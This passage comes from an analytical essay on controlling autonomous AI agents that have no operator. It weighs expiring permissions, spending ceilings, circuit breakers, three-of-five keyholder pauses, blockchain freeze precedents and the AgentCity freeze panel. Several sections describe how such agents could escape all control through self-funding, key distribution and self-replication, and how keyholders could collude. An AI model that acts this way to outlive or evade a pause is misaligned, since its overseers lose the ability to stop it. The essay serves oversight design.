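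Hu and Rong see this kind of coordinated action, and agents' dependence on paid services in general, as possible ways to govern agents that nobody controls directly. Getting everyone to act is difficult. If each of the three hosts independently had an 80 per cent chance of complying with a request, all three would comply only about half the time. A rule that made hosts liable if they kept serving a harmful agent after a warning would improve those odds. It would also help a government that wanted to silence a harmless agent, so the warning should come from a court or another body whose decisions people can challenge.

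### Limits set before release

A built-in limit applies from the start, whereas outside parties have to notice a problem before they can respond. The limit is most reliable when it is in the smart contract that holds the agent's money, because manipulating the model can't change that contract.

Ordinary agent wallets already offer permissions that expire. These have an extra advantage for an agent without an operator, because its spending stops unless someone renews them. If everyone responsible for the agent dies or loses interest, it can't go on paying its bills for decades.

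A fixed end date allows no renewal. In the earlier example of a fault that cost customers $50 a day, a 90-day life would limit the damage to $4,500 even if nobody noticed the fault. The deployer would have to replace even a good agent every 90 days, but could correct mistakes each time. Customers would need to know the end date so they didn't pay for work due after it. Spore.fun's deadlines for its agents' tokens were a conditional version of this idea.

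Spending ceilings are also well established, but a ceiling that nobody can adjust causes trouble. The translation agent costs $28 a day to run. If its contract allowed $30 a day and the model provider raised its price by 10 per cent, the agent's costs would rise to $30.20 and it would have to turn away work. A ceiling of $60 would allow for much larger price rises, but would double what a thief could take each day. A deployer who doesn't want to guess years of future prices has to let somebody change the ceiling.

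Circuit breakers automatically pause activity when something measurable goes wrong, such as an agent paying ten new recipients in an hour. Blockchain services already use them. Elem and Talmon record an automatic pause at the trading service Balancer in November 2025. They also describe a newer system, which the network Linea adopted in January 2026. It simulates every transaction in advance and drops any that would break a rule a service has registered. For example, a rule might forbid making a healthy account liable to forced sale in a single step.

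This system blocks exactly what its rule forbids. Elem and Talmon's claim that it produces no false positives by construction is true only in that sense, since a badly written rule would still block legitimate payments. Neither kind of breaker can judge work done outside the blockchain. If the translation agent mistranslated "15 days" as "50 days", every payment would still look normal.

### A pause that needs three of five keyholders

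A deployer might also let a group of people pause the agent, since people can judge things that a fixed rule can't. For example, the contract that holds the agent's money could stop all payments when three of five keyholders sign. The keyholders might be an insurer, an auditor, a consumer group, a university and the deployer, in different countries. After payments stopped, the agent would keep running until the prepaid rent on its machine ran out.

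The same five people could instead have to renew the agent's permission every week. The two designs fail in different ways:

| What happens | The agent runs until three keyholders pause it | The agent stops unless three keyholders renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Two are unreachable | The other three can pause it, but only if they all agree | The other three can renew it, but only if they all agree |
| Three are unreachable | Nobody can pause it | It stops within a week |
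| Three collude | They can pause it for a ransom, or refuse to pause it when it does harm | They can withhold renewal for a ransom, or renew it while it does harm |

If restarting also takes three signatures and three keyholders disappear during a pause, the agent stays paused for good and its money stays locked up.

Short absences are a minor problem. If each keyholder has a 90 per cent chance of answering within an hour, at least three will answer about 99 per cent of the time. Permanent losses matter much more. If each has a 5 per cent chance every year of dying, closing down or losing the key, and nobody replaces them, there is only about a one in four chance that three are left after 20 years. (Both figures assume that the keyholders' absences are independent.)

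A long-lived agent needs a way to appoint new keyholders, or a renewal rule that stops it when too few remain. The renewal rule is safer for strangers, because if the keyholders neglect the agent, it stops instead of running uncontrolled. A careful deployer would include both the renewal rule and a way to pause the agent immediately between renewals.

The keyholders' powers matter as much as the number who must agree. Three colluders who can only pause payments can demand a ransom from the business but can't take its $2,000. If their keys can also change the contract, they can take everything.

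### Freeze quickly, decide slowly

Blockchain groups already share emergency powers of this kind. Over a weekend in April 2026, a thief stole $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service. Part of the money was in ether on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Nine of the twelve members of Arbitrum's Security Council approved a freeze, according to Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* (2026). The freeze came late on Monday. It covered about $71 million, roughly a quarter of the total, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

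The council can't release the money without a further action by Arbitrum's governance, according to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). The Sui network divided authority in a similar way in May 2025, after the theft from the trading service Cetus. According to Elem and Talmon, a smaller body first froze $162 million, and a vote with 90.9 per cent support by stake then authorised its recovery. This division lets a small group act fast enough to prevent further losses and leaves the choice of who should get the money to a vote, which is better suited to that decision.

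*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents. Two independent programs would compare an agent's behaviour with its usual pattern. An anomaly would trigger a "Deterministic Freeze", which stops the suspicious work without waiting for a person. A human Override Panel would then examine the evidence and decide whether to lift the freeze or impose a penalty.

At least five members of the panel would have to take part, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Nobody could judge a case that involved an agent they were associated with, or be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row. A two-thirds majority could punish a corrupt member by taking the deposit they had put down. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough members would cost 67 to 80 per cent of the value at stake. But this assumes that no member would accept a bribe smaller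 than their deposit, and someone who doesn't expect to get caught might take far less.

AgentCity is a proposal, and its planned experiment would only simulate the human panel. It also gives every agent a human owner who bears the penalties, so it would have to be changed for an agent without one. Unusual activity may also be legitimate. If the translation agent won its first large customer, for example, a detector might freeze it. Human review is therefore essential, but a slow review could ruin a legitimate business.

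### Why the pause should come first

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* gives a practical reason to design a pause early. Its agent on Solana's test network can't keep running without a working blockchain, enough money, its host's proofs and its oracle's signatures. The operator controls the proofs and the signatures. Nobody can rewrite the rules on the blockchain, because the developer permanently gave up that power on August 2, 2026.

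The agent's need for money is a built-in limit on how long it can run. In the longest test of this feature, the account began with enough money above the minimum balance for 200 steps and paid for 168 of them. In a separate test on another agent, the account fell below the minimum and the blockchain rejected the next step. This shows the limit works, but anyone can keep the agent running longer by sending it more money.

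*Internalising the Identity Primitive* then considers planned improvements, each of which would remove one of these ways to stop the agent. If the agent earned and spent its own money, its funder couldn't stop it by withdrawing support. If several machines or an enclave held its key, the operator would lose control of the host. Replacing the single oracle with a committee would remove the last switch held by one person. If the agent could also create descendants, it would fund and copy itself, and no single operator could halt it.

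The paper concludes that a vote-to-pause mechanism should come before self-funding and replication. A committee could use it to suspend a flagged agent. Neither the committee nor the mechanism exists yet.

This order seems right because a pause can't be added once the rules are permanent. Each improvement looks reasonable alone, so a developer could remove the last means of control without deciding to. But pausing one agent might leave its descendants running. The planned design would derive each descendant's key from its parent's and make the relationship verifiable on the blockchain. This could let a committee pause a whole family if the rules allowed it.

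### Does a pause bring back the trusted party?

A shared pause faces the same objection as a kill switch, that it defeats the purpose of such agents, because it may bring back the trusted party their builders wanted to remove. Elem and Talmon add that an override may reduce confidence even if nobody uses it. The Arbitrum freeze had a clear justification but still set off a debate about decentralisation, according to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026).

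The council froze the money by temporarily changing a contract on Ethereum, moving the ether without its holder's consent and then restoring the original contract. It could do the same to holders who are not thieves, which gives the objection some force.

The reply is that power shared under fixed rules differs from one operator's power. Suppose each possible keyholder has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest. A single operator would then be dishonest one time in 20, but three or more of five independent keyholders would be dishonest only about one time in 860. The calculation fails if the five work for the same company or answer to the same government, because they are then close to being one party. Assessing such a pause therefore requires knowing who the keyholders are and who could put pressure on them.

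The rules can also keep the power narrow. A pause might stop payments but not redirect them, and might end after seven days unless a larger group extends it. The automatic end matters because emergency powers tend to last. Elem and Talmon cite Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948. Narrow powers may also be as effective as broad ones. In their analysis of 705 attacks on blockchain services, interventions aimed at single accounts or features contained the damage at least as well as broader ones, and were slightly faster at the median. None of this evidence comes from AI agents, but it gives designers little reason to demand broad powers.

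A pause therefore doesn't have to recreate an operator. A shared pause even fits Hu and Rong's definition of sovereignty, because no single party can use it. It can't satisfy someone who thinks no group should ever be able to interfere, but that person has to accept every mistake the agent makes.

### Can central control prevent such agents?

Even a good pause function helps only if developers include it, and some won't. This is consistent with what Qu and colleagues claim, that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't prevent them.

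Probably no set of controls can guarantee that there will never be an agent that no single party can stop. This is a weak argument against having the controls, because the harm depends largely on how many such agents there are and how long they last. Suppose people launch 100 harmful agents, each of which would run for a year if left alone. If suppliers stop 90 of them after ten days and miss the other ten, the total running time falls from 36,500 days to 4,550, or by about seven-eighths. The harm might fall by less than that, because the agents that survive could be the richest or most capable.

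Qu and colleagues suggest measures for the services that agents use. Cloud companies could watch for unusual patterns in automated rentals of their machines. Websites could make fully automated participation more costly, or check that a human is present before sensitive actions. Some websites already make such checks, but using these measures to govern self-sovereign agents is only a proposal. They would also inconvenience people who use ordinary agents to shop or book travel.

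Hosts and marketplaces could be more selective by asking a long-running agent for proof of either a responsible operator or a working shared pause. Honest deployers could provide this fairly easily, and suppliers wouldn't have to treat every automated customer as a threat. Nobody has shown that this would work at scale, and Allen and colleagues still consider it an open research question which defences will work against unstoppable agents. An agent that provided neither proof might still run on its owner's hardware, but it would have a harder time finding customers and another machine to run on.
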